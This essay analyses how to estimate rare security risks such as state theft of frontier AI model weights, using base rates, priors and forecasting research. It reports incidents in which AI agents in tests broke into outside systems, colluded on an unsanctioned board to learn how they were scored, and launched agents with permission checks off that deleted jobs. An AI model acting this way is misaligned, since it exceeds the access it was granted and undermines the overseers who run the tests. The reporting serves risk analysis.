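In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

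A month before the break-in, an analyst at Hugging Face could have consulted records of attacks by criminals, spies and disgruntled employees. Those records would not have shown how often another company's test subjects break in to learn about their marks.

If an event hasn't occurred in *n* years, its yearly rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Twenty-five years without an attack of this kind would therefore suggest a rate below 0.12 a year. But this assumes that the attack was possible throughout those years. If agents capable of it had existed for only one year, the limit would be three attacks a year, which rules out very little.

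Some breaches by AI models are now on record. ITPro also reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. But the models involved are already old. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra, a model it was still preparing, had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. AI companies also have good reason to change how they run the tests that led to these breaches, so the number of breaches in 2026 may be of little use for predicting the number in 2027.

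### Whether forecasters can model the trend

A changing threat is still predictable if the change follows a rule that forecasters can find in the data. Someone who noticed that incidents were doubling would have forecast 32 for the following year instead of relying on the misleading average of 6.2. Edwards and colleagues also looked for a trend before concluding that there wasn't one.

A few years of data seldom reveal the rule behind a trend. Yearly counts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 fit both a doubling curve and a certain fourth-degree polynomial perfectly. For the sixth year, the doubling curve gives 32 and the polynomial gives 31, so the choice between them hardly matters for next year's budget. By the tenth year, the doubling curve gives 512 and the polynomial gives 256. Doubling is the simpler rule, but a forecaster can't tell from the five counts alone whether it is the right one.

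Trends also end. Maillart and Sornette used a curve for the growth in incidents that rises to infinity on 20 July 2006. Such growth can't continue, and they took the curve's shape as a sign of an impending change. The rate levelled off, but the curve couldn't have shown this in advance because it was also compatible with a collapse or slower growth.

AISI has erred in the other direction, repeatedly underestimating the pace of progress. It had sensibly warned that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", but developers need a prediction to decide how much to spend on next year's defences.

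Even with an accurate forecast of how long a task AI models can complete, the developer wouldn't know how many thefts to expect. Suppose stealing the weights would take an expert 40 hours, and AI models can reliably complete 10-hour tasks. That task length would have to double twice, which would take about nine months at AISI's faster rate and 16 months at its slower one. The number of thefts might not change before then, and could rise sharply afterwards. Zero Energy is a small example. The success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra, so a chart of earlier success rates would have been flat.

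Trends are therefore more reliable for predicting the next year than the next five, and for predicting gradual changes than when a defence may suddenly fail. The developer can partly address this by dating its claims and repeating its tests when better tools appear, but some tests are too slow. Hiring teams to test whether ten criminals would fail after a year of trying takes at least a year, even if all the teams work at once. If AISI's February trend continued, AI models would by then be completing tasks nearly six times as long as when the teams began.

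## Rare intrusions by states and the missing base rate

An insurer can estimate the risk of burglary in a town by dividing last year's burglaries by the number of houses. This gives a base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined period. Calculating a base rate for state theft of frontier weights (those of the most capable models of their time) would require a list of thefts and a count of the developers exposed to them. Only a handful of companies train such models, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation that a state has stolen weights from any of these companies.

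### What is publicly known

In its study of how to protect model weights, however, RAND (2024) counted one known irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The known case is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked it. Both leaks apparently came from people with permission to hold the weights, so they are little evidence of how hard it is to break in.

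Thieves have also taken other secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files, including designs for the company's AI chips. In early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology, according to SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns* (2024). Anthropic itself exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents in March 2026 through a default setting that made them public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

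In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They could query the model but did not get its weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's network, by collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

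There is little evidence of states trying to steal model weights. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent malicious emails to its employees, without success. It isn't clear that the group was after weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in which people used Claude against others, so they don't count as attempts to steal it.

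In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had warned of serious risks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from state-backed hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that Reuters could not verify the report. *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet, notes that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since it told the Financial Times that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

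### What a clean record shows

The 3/*n* limit used for the years before the Hugging Face break-in also applies to thefts of weights, with *n* counted in developer-years (one developer exposed for one year) instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who claimed zero mortality.

If thefts happen at random, at an average rate of λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is

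P(no thefts) = e^(−λ*n*).

The probability of a clean record falls to 5% when the rate λ is about 3/*n*, and is lower for any higher rate. The upper 95% confidence bound on λ is therefore about 3/*n*.

Suppose ten developers have each gone five years without a theft. That makes 50 developer-years and gives an upper bound of 6% on each developer's annual chance of a theft. To bring the bound down to 1%, the ten would need about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 30 years each.

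This assumes that someone would notice every theft. If developers detected only 30% of thefts (another hypothetical figure), 50 developer-years would count as only 15, and the bound would rise to 20%. Getting below 1% would then take 1,000 developer-years, or a century for ten developers.

A rate of zero fits the record even better than 6% does, so the bound doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 6%. It also doesn't limit future thefts to three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) lists a similar reading among the rule's misuses. If the rate were 6%, the next 50 developer-years would bring three thefts on average, with a 35% chance of more than three.

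The answer also depends on which events the analyst counts. Counting one leak by an authorised person raises the bound for 50 developer-years from 6% to about 9.5%, and counting two raises it to about 12.6%. An estimate of how often weights are stolen or leaked should include these leaks, but an assessment of defences against foreign spies should probably leave them out.

The calculation also treats the ten developers as independent. If they all relied on one cloud supplier, a single flaw might expose all of them. In the extreme case where all ten were always robbed together or not at all, five years without a theft would count as five observations instead of 50, and the bound would be 60% a year.

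### How likely anyone is to notice

Nobody knows what share of weight thefts a developer would detect. Two of Anthropic's other failures, both described on rud.is, are reasons not to assume it is close to 100%.

In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to launch more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of these agents, so it found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If an agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert Anthropic.

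In the other case, Anthropic left its filters for dangerous biological content switched off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who were giving feedback on its models. This affected about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught, so the empty log looked as if there had been no misuse. Anthropic later reviewed retained transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

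A search for past incidents helps only if it is wide enough. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) asked which models and periods the review had covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. The same questions matter just as much in a search for past thefts of model weights.

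### The missing count of attempts

Even with perfect detection, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the risk of theft but doesn't measure the strength of the defences. To learn about strength, the developer would need to know how many serious attempts had failed. The table gives the highest success rate per attempt consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, for hypothetical numbers of attempts.

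| Serious attempts over 50 developer-years | If every theft is detected | If 30% of thefts are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 19% |

If states made 50 serious attempts and all of them failed, the defences are good, but three failed attempts would be consistent with defences that fail more often than not. The public record doesn't show how many attempts states made, and developers may not know either, since a skilled intruder who gives up may leave as few traces as one who succeeds.

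States may have made few attempts so far because they can get much of what they want by distilling a model, downloading an open-weight one or hiring people who know how to build one. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the other routes, according to rud.is. It also excludes states with new chains of zero-day flaws from the attackers its protections are meant to stop, and says that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. This makes it harder to explain the clean record by strong defences alone, though Anthropic may be wrong about its competitors.

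### Why the starting assumption dominates

Since the record settles so little, an analyst's conclusion depends heavily on what he or she believed beforehand. Bayesian statisticians express such a belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, written Gamma(*a*, *b*). It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* thefts in *b* developer-years, so its mean is *a*/*b*. After *n* more developer-years without a theft, the mean becomes

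*a* / (*b* + *n*).

Two hypothetical analysts start with different priors. The pessimist's is Gamma(2, 10), with a mean of 20% a year, and the optimist's is Gamma(0.1, 10), with a mean of 1%. After both see 50 clean developer-years, the pessimist's estimate falls to 2/60, or about 3.3%, and the optimist's to 0.1/60, or about 0.17%.

Both estimates have fallen by a factor of six, but the pessimist's is still 20 times the optimist's. That ratio would be the same after a thousand clean developer-years, because with these priors a clean record always shrinks both estimates in the same proportion. A single theft during the 50 developer-years would have brought the estimates much closer together, at 5% and 1.8%.

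An apparently neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because different neutral priors can give very different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a hypothetical new drug given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. Standard priors meant to represent ignorance give limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on an older drug, which harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, gives a limit of 0.11%.

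Choosing the most cautious figure for one risk can also lead to a less cautious estimate of another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. Assuming the highest false-positive rate that the 3/*n* rule allowed was cautious for judging the test, but it gave her only a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on medical advice and put the chance at 5.3%.

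Something similar could happen with an alarm that has never gone off on the weights file. Security staff who assume the highest plausible rate of false alarms may dismiss the first real alarm too quickly.

### Why testing could not settle it for aircraft

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that nobody could establish such a low rate by running the software and waiting for it to fail.

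They also used a gamma prior. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*.

For someone with no prior knowledge, in a specially defined sense, a program that has run for time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. It therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first need to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing it fail. If they need a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe before testing that the program can run for a million.

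By the same formula, after 50 developer-years without a theft, the optimist puts the chance of at least one theft among ten developers over the next five years at 6%, and the pessimist puts it at 70%.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first. In the command-and-control system Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would hardly matter to an airline, but an attacker who found it could trigger it the same day.

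A limit of 1% a year on thefts of weights is hard to verify because ten developers gain only ten developer-years of experience each year, and in some of those nobody may attack. The limit comes to about one theft per million hours, which is roughly a thousand times less strict than a limit of one failure in a billion hours for aircraft software. But an airline fleet can build up millions of hours in a year, and every hour of ordinary flying tests the software.

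In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence, and how much confidence people want in the claim.

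Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected wanted to stop demanding probabilities for design faults, believing that such figures encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation can show that there is little reason for confidence, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on the system. Their reply is a good argument for calculating the range from 6% to 70%, but a poor one for publishing either figure alone.

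### Which past intrusions are comparable

The two analysts might try to settle their disagreement by looking at state intrusions into other organisations. They would have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take the base rate. Three well-documented intrusions illustrate the difficulty.

- *SolarWinds, 2020.* Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received it, and the US government later said that the spies had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the operation some nine months after the first infected updates went out.
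- *Microsoft's cloud email, 2023.* Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials, then read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed first and told Microsoft. When a US government review board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.
- *Microsoft's own network, from late 2023.* The Russian service behind the SolarWinds operation guessed the password of an old test account. It read the email of senior executives and later got into some of the company's source code.

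How many events the SolarWinds operation counts as depends on what an analyst wants to estimate. A single campaign against one software supplier put a back door in thousands of networks and led to serious intrusions at about 109 organisations. An analyst would count one event to estimate how often spies compromise a supplier, but about 109 to estimate how often organisations are harmed through their suppliers, and those 109 intrusions were not independent.

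Analysts can choose the denominator just as freely. The figures in this table are invented, but a reasonable analyst might use any of its rows as the reference class for model weights.

| Reference class | Company-years | Known state intrusions | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 large technology companies over ten years | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% |
| The five largest cloud companies over ten years | 50 | 4 | 8% |
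| Companies guarding a single secret that a rival state badly wants | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The rates differ by a factor of about thirty, though the arithmetic is correct. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Littlewood and Strigini described the same two sources of error in judging a new program by its predecessors. The sample may be too small to represent the class, and the new program may not belong to the class. They added that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products are. There doesn't seem to be such a measure for two companies' defences either.

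The spies also differed in their goal, reading email rather than copying the weights of a frontier model. RAND notes that such weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot or block. But the intruders at Microsoft reached source code, which is closer to what a thief of weights would want.

The three cases show that states can get into rich technology companies with large security teams and stay there for weeks or months, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a frontier developer is almost immune to intrusion. But the cases don't show how often an intruder would go on to take the weights, so the optimist could accept all three and still think theft is unlikely.

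### What the databases leave out

Several organisations keep lists of intrusions by states. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known state-sponsored operations dating back to 2005. Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists significant incidents, including attacks on governments and defence and technology companies. These lists are useful for finding examples and studying which states attack whom.

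Lists of intrusions attributed to states are much less useful for calculating a rate. An intrusion usually gets onto a list only if someone notices it, makes it public and blames a state. The lists contain few failed attempts, because victims rarely publicise them, and they don't record the companies that nobody attacked.

OpenAI detected a breach in 2023 and told its staff that April, but it didn't inform the FBI, and the public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, according to SC Media. A researcher counting breaches at AI developers at the end of 2023 would have missed it. If developers detected 30% of thefts and disclosed half of those, the public record would include only 15% of thefts. For 50 developer-years with no publicly known theft, the upper bound would then be 40%.

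Governments know of intrusions that the public doesn't. When RAND compiled its list of ways to steal AI model weights, it looked for evidence that attackers had used each method. For a few advanced methods used by states, it relied on several experts who said such attacks had happened, although the evidence was not public. Somebody with access to secret records could calculate a better base rate, but outsiders couldn't check it.

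Databases of AI incidents also often depend on news coverage, which is a further problem. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), classifies an article about Anthropic's August risk report as a "hazard" and not an "incident", on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred. But the report covered the deleted jobs, as well as tests in which models had acted against real targets on the internet. The monitor's explanation is AI-generated and concerns a single article, which may not have mentioned these events. Someone who counted only "incidents" would miss them unless another entry included them.

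### Learning from near misses

If thefts are too rare to count, developers could count attempts that partly succeeded. Nuclear regulators in the United States do something similar. When equipment fails at a reactor without causing an accident, they estimate how likely the failure was to damage the core. Adding up these probabilities gives some idea of the risk, even in years without an accident.

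Here is how it might work for weights, with invented figures. Ten developers record 20 intrusions into their internal networks over 50 developer-years. If each intruder had a 2% chance of going on to copy the weights, the expected number of thefts would be 0.4, or 0.8% per developer-year. With a 10% chance, it would be two, or 4% per developer-year.

The 20 intrusions are real observations, which improves on counting zero thefts. The estimate still depends on the chance of completing the last step, but developers could test that by giving hired teams the same access the intruders had and seeing how many reach a decoy file.

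An incident helps in estimating the risk of weight theft only if it involved a route an attacker could use to reach the weights. The contractors who obtained the key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 did so through a supplier's platform, not the company's main service. Their success is evidence of how well Anthropic's suppliers protect access to the models, but we can infer very little from it about whether a spy could copy the weights.

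The intrusions that developers notice are also unlikely to be typical. Most of the 20 may be clumsy criminals with perhaps a 2% chance of succeeding, while a state's best team, which nobody noticed, might have had a 50% chance. The method would then miss the attackers who matter most.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in its booster rockets on several flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that officials had treated the limited depth of the erosion as a safety margin, even though the seals were not supposed to erode at all. A developer that stops an intruder one step from the weights could make the same mistake by taking the success of the last barrier as proof that its defences work.

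### How well experts forecast rare events

Forecasters can use evidence that never enters a database, such as secret intelligence or knowledge of a particular network. RAND, for example, asked experts how feasible various attacks would be for different kinds of attacker. But it is hard to know how much to trust such judgements when the events are rare.

Expert estimates of rare events have a mixed record at best. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers were close, but someone choosing between the two groups in 1985 would have had few accidents to go on. More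 recently, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat its Zero Energy network, and the prediction failed.

The organisers of later forecasting tournaments did identify people who were consistently more accurate than others, mainly on questions with answers within about a year. They could do so because these people had answered a great many questions. Predictions of weight theft don't provide that kind of feedback.

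Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten developers a 1% chance of theft every year, when the true chance is 3%. Even if every theft were detected, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in five years, and the forecaster's estimate would then look reasonable. Over ten years the chance falls to about 5%, but by then both the developers and the attackers would have changed.

The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, makes the error even harder to see. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% will on average score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 1%. But a developer who used the 3% forecast to decide how much to spend on security would calculate an expected loss three times as large.

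Forecasts of more frequent events are easier to check. An expert could predict how many developers will report an intrusion into their internal networks next year, or how many of 20 hired teams will reach a decoy file. A good record on such questions would be a reason to take the same expert's estimate of theft more seriously. It wouldn't show that the estimate was calibrated, because someone can be good at predicting break-ins and still misjudge what a state's best team would do once inside.

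## Security numbers that have been checked against outcomes

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed much of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008 to see what evidence supported it. He classified each method by its view of security, what it quantified, what it assumed, and how it had been validated. Some researchers had only worked through an invented example. Others had run a simulation, given a theoretical argument, or compared their method with data from real systems. Only real data can show that a number tracks security in use, and Verendel found so little validation of this kind that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear".

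Many of the methods also relied on assumptions borrowed from other fields. Engineers predicting when a machine will break down may assume that its parts fail independently and at a steady rate, and they can check this against records of past failures. Security researchers often made similar assumptions without evidence that they held for attacks. Verendel called quantified security a weak hypothesis because hardly anyone had tested it, but he said he wasn't rejecting the idea of quantification.

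The security specialist Adam Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that the hypothesis was too broad. He argued that nobody would claim a number can correctly represent "health", but many aspects of health can be usefully measured. He suggested testing narrower claims, for instance that quantification can make the confidentiality of information "less bad". One of his readers pointed out that Verendel was criticising attempts to measure security as a whole, so the two may not have disagreed much.

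The comparison with health is a good one, but it sets a demanding standard. Doctors trust blood pressure readings because researchers followed large numbers of people and found that those with high readings had more strokes. A security metric needs the same kind of follow-up. Another reader, who signed himself Cormac and was presumably Herley, predicted that repeating Verendel's survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. Six years after the survey, Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015) were still studying the lack of validation in *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods*. But by then some researchers had begun to test narrower measures against later outcomes.

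### Forecasting breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider can observe. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five were signs of poor management, such as websites with certificates that browsers don't trust. Nearly all the others described how many of the organisation's internet addresses appeared on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how those numbers changed over time.

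The researchers used more than 1,000 incidents reported between August 2013 and the end of 2014. To test prediction, they trained a machine-learning program on only the earlier incidents, covering roughly the first half of the victims, and then used it to distinguish later victims from randomly chosen organisations with no reported incident. It flagged 90% of the victims and 10% of the others. In the largest collection of incidents, it was about as accurate up to a year ahead as it was a month ahead.

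Even so, nearly all of its warnings would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues divided the internet into about 2.9 million separately owned blocks of addresses, of which fewer than 1,000 were known victims. If there were 1,000 victims, the program would flag 900 of them along with about 290,000 others, so only about one warning in 320 would be followed by a reported incident. A program that classified every organisation as safe would be useless, yet it would be right more than 99% of the time, as Liu and colleagues point out.

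The forecasts could still be useful to an insurer, which doesn't have to know which customers will suffer a breach as long as it can charge the riskier group more. On the same figures, a flagged organisation is about 80 times as likely to report an incident as an unflagged one.

The program's real performance could be better or worse than these figures. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been victims that did not report a breach, since Liu and colleagues believe incidents are vastly under-reported. But a randomly chosen owner of internet addresses might be a small firm whose breaches nobody would write about, so the program may have learned partly to recognise organisations whose breaches get reported. A tougher test would compare each victim with a company of similar size in the same industry.

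The blacklist data may explain why the forecasts stayed accurate for so long. The length and frequency of an organisation's bad periods contributed about twice as much to the prediction as the number of blacklisted addresses. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an organisation's people and procedures change more slowly than the threats it faces. If a company was slow to clean up infected machines last year, it will probably be slow this year, whatever the latest infection is.

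Two of the researchers were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics, and the paper promotes the method as a way for businesses to assess suppliers and for insurers to set terms. This is a reason to want outsiders to repeat the results, though it doesn't invalidate them.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each publicly listed vulnerability, the probability that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, publishes new scores every day.

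Many companies decide which flaws to fix by using CVSS, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Ties at the Top* (2026) explains that the CVSS base score describes properties of the flaw itself and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to exploit it. Different evaluators have also given the same flaw different scores.

The two systems can lead to very different amounts of work. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, a security company that helped create EPSS, compares them on about 239,000 flaws. A company that fixed every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher would fix about 121,000. It would cover 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following month, but only about 6% of its repairs would be to exploited flaws. With EPSS, it could cover roughly the same share by fixing about 14,000 flaws, 47% of them exploited.

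The current version is better still by its developer's own measure. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced it for release on 15 June 2026. It scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The score depends only on how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, so it can't test calibration. Halving every probability, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. The company says it also improved calibration, but its announcement gives no figures.

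Outsiders can download the scores but can't rebuild the model, because FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). Companies with a commercial interest also produce the scores and fund research on them. Empirical Security generates the scores that FIRST publishes and sells customers hourly updates, according to its *EPSS Models*. It also promotes a model of its own with self-reported results. Tenable, which sells security software, sponsored the study behind the favourable findings in its *EPSS zeigt starke Leistung bei der Vorhersage von Exploits*.

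Other evaluations are less favourable. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a test of 28,377 vulnerabilities in which an EPSS cut-off of 8.8% caught only 48.9% of the flaws it was supposed to catch. A company can lower the cut-off to miss fewer, but it then has more to fix. The same paper describes a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, in which only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. A company's choice of system will therefore largely determine what it fixes first, although the disagreement doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong, because they measure different things.

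*FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when serious flaws enter the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Some scores may be missing because attacks began before the flaw was public, so EPSS could not yet score it. The catalogue records when officials listed a flaw, not when attackers first used it, so it is hard to tell how much warning EPSS gave in the other cases. *FORGE* also objects that EPSS treats published attack code as a warning sign without checking that the code works. Checking would probably improve the forecasts, but unchecked code can still be a useful warning sign if attacks tend to follow its publication.

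EPSS also shows that prediction can remain possible when the threat changes. Version 3 became only slightly less accurate over two years, and its developers then replaced it. They could see the decline because they were recording attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month and could compare each forecast with the result after 30 days.

But EPSS doesn't measure the strength of any particular system. A score of 90% means that someone will probably exploit the flaw somewhere. The score doesn't account for the defences around an individual server, so the flaw might be harmless on the developer's network. EPSS also gives no score to a thief's private zero-day.

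### Whether defences reduce incidents

Some of the best evidence on how much a security control helps concerns multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, compared Microsoft business accounts with and without it. They estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2% overall and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked.

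The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a much smaller benefit from multifactor authentication in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Organisations that used it widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. The strongest association was with hardening, which means turning off unneeded features and tightening settings. Organisations that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident.

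The two results for multifactor authentication are compatible, because one concerns accounts and the other concerns whole organisations. If 30% of incidents start with a stolen or guessed password, and multifactor authentication stops 99% of those, an organisation's total falls by about 30%. An organisation without the control would have 1.4 times as many incidents, just as Marsh McLennan found. The 30% is invented, but the example shows how a control can stop nearly all the attacks it targets and still only modestly reduce an organisation's risk.

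The figure for hardening is more difficult to interpret because organisations that harden their systems carefully probably do many other things well too, and some of the apparent benefit may come from those. Applicants for insurance also have a reason to exaggerate their precautions, and the claims leave out losses that were uninsured or too small to claim. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, and Microsoft sells login systems, so neither is disinterested. Insurers lose money if they misjudge their customers' risks, so they have a reason to estimate those risks accurately, but not to publish the estimates.

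Studies of security controls can also make good defences look harmful, as Woods and Rainer Böhme (2021) explain in their research review, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*. Researchers can't observe an organisation's security directly, so they use indicators such as its spending or how promptly it installs updates. The number of breaches depends on security, but also on how many people attack the organisation and how much it exposes to them. If researchers ignore these other factors, they may find that organisations that spend more or install updates promptly have more breaches.

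In a hypothetical group of 100 banks and 100 small shops, strong defences halve the yearly chance of a breach, from 40% to 20% for a bank and from 4% to 2% for a shop. But 80 of the banks have strong defences, and only 20 of the shops do. The 100 well-defended organisations suffer about 16 breaches a year, and the 100 poorly defended ones about 11. A researcher who didn't separate banks from shops would conclude that strong defences increase the risk.

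Well-defended organisations may also detect more of the intrusions they suffer. If one company suffers 10 intrusions and detects 80% of them, it reports eight. Another that suffers 20 and detects 30% reports six and looks safer. Jansen gives the example of antivirus software that starts to find more viruses, which could mean that attacks have increased, the software has improved, or the organisation's other defences are failing.

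Woods and Böhme found that, when studies account for threat and exposure, indicators of security help to explain which organisations suffer breaches, especially when a study combines several of them. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their five signs of poor management were the worst predictors when used alone, but added more than any other group of measurements when used alongside the rest.

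### The case for rough numbers

Hubbard and Seiersen think that security specialists give up on measurement too easily. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), they define a measurement as a reduction in uncertainty, based on observation and expressed as a quantity. It doesn't have to be exact, and sometimes a very small sample is enough.

One of their examples is the rule of five. If you take five cases at random from any population, there is a 93.75% chance that the population's median lies between the smallest and the largest. Each case has a one-in-two chance of being above the median, so all five will be above it one time in 32, and all five will be below it one time in 32. That leaves

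1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.9375.

Suppose the developer wants to know how quickly it cancels the logins of people who leave. It picks five former employees at random and finds delays of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 days. The median delay for all former employees is probably between 2 and 20 days. That range is wide, but if the developer's rule is to cancel logins within one day, the developer already knows enough to act.

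Their second argument is that a decision implies a number even if nobody states it. Suppose a control costs $5 million a year, and a developer thinks a theft of its weights would cost $1 billion. A manager who says the risk can't be quantified still has to decide whether to buy the control. If the decision depends only on expected loss, refusing implies a belief that the control would lower the yearly chance of theft by less than half a percentage point. If the manager wrote that figure down, a colleague could challenge it.

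Hubbard and Seiersen also want to test the people who provide the numbers. They ask people questions with known answers and have them give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer. Untrained people's ranges usually contain the answer much less than 90% of the time, and practice with feedback improves their ranges.

I think the argument about unstated numbers is largely right, but it doesn't apply to everyone. A manager who chooses the option with the least bad worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend when probabilities are unknown, isn't committed to any particular probability. Writing a guess down doesn't make it more accurate, and it may lead people to rely on it too much. Verendel's thesis, *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, warns that people don't always handle quantitative information rationally, so risk figures could lead to bad security decisions.

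The rule of five also shows a limit of this approach. It works for cancelled logins because the developer can look up five cases. Nobody can draw a random sample of five state thefts of frontier weights, so an honest expert may only be able to offer a very wide range. That could be enough for some decisions, but the range may be too wide to help a developer choose between two expensive controls.

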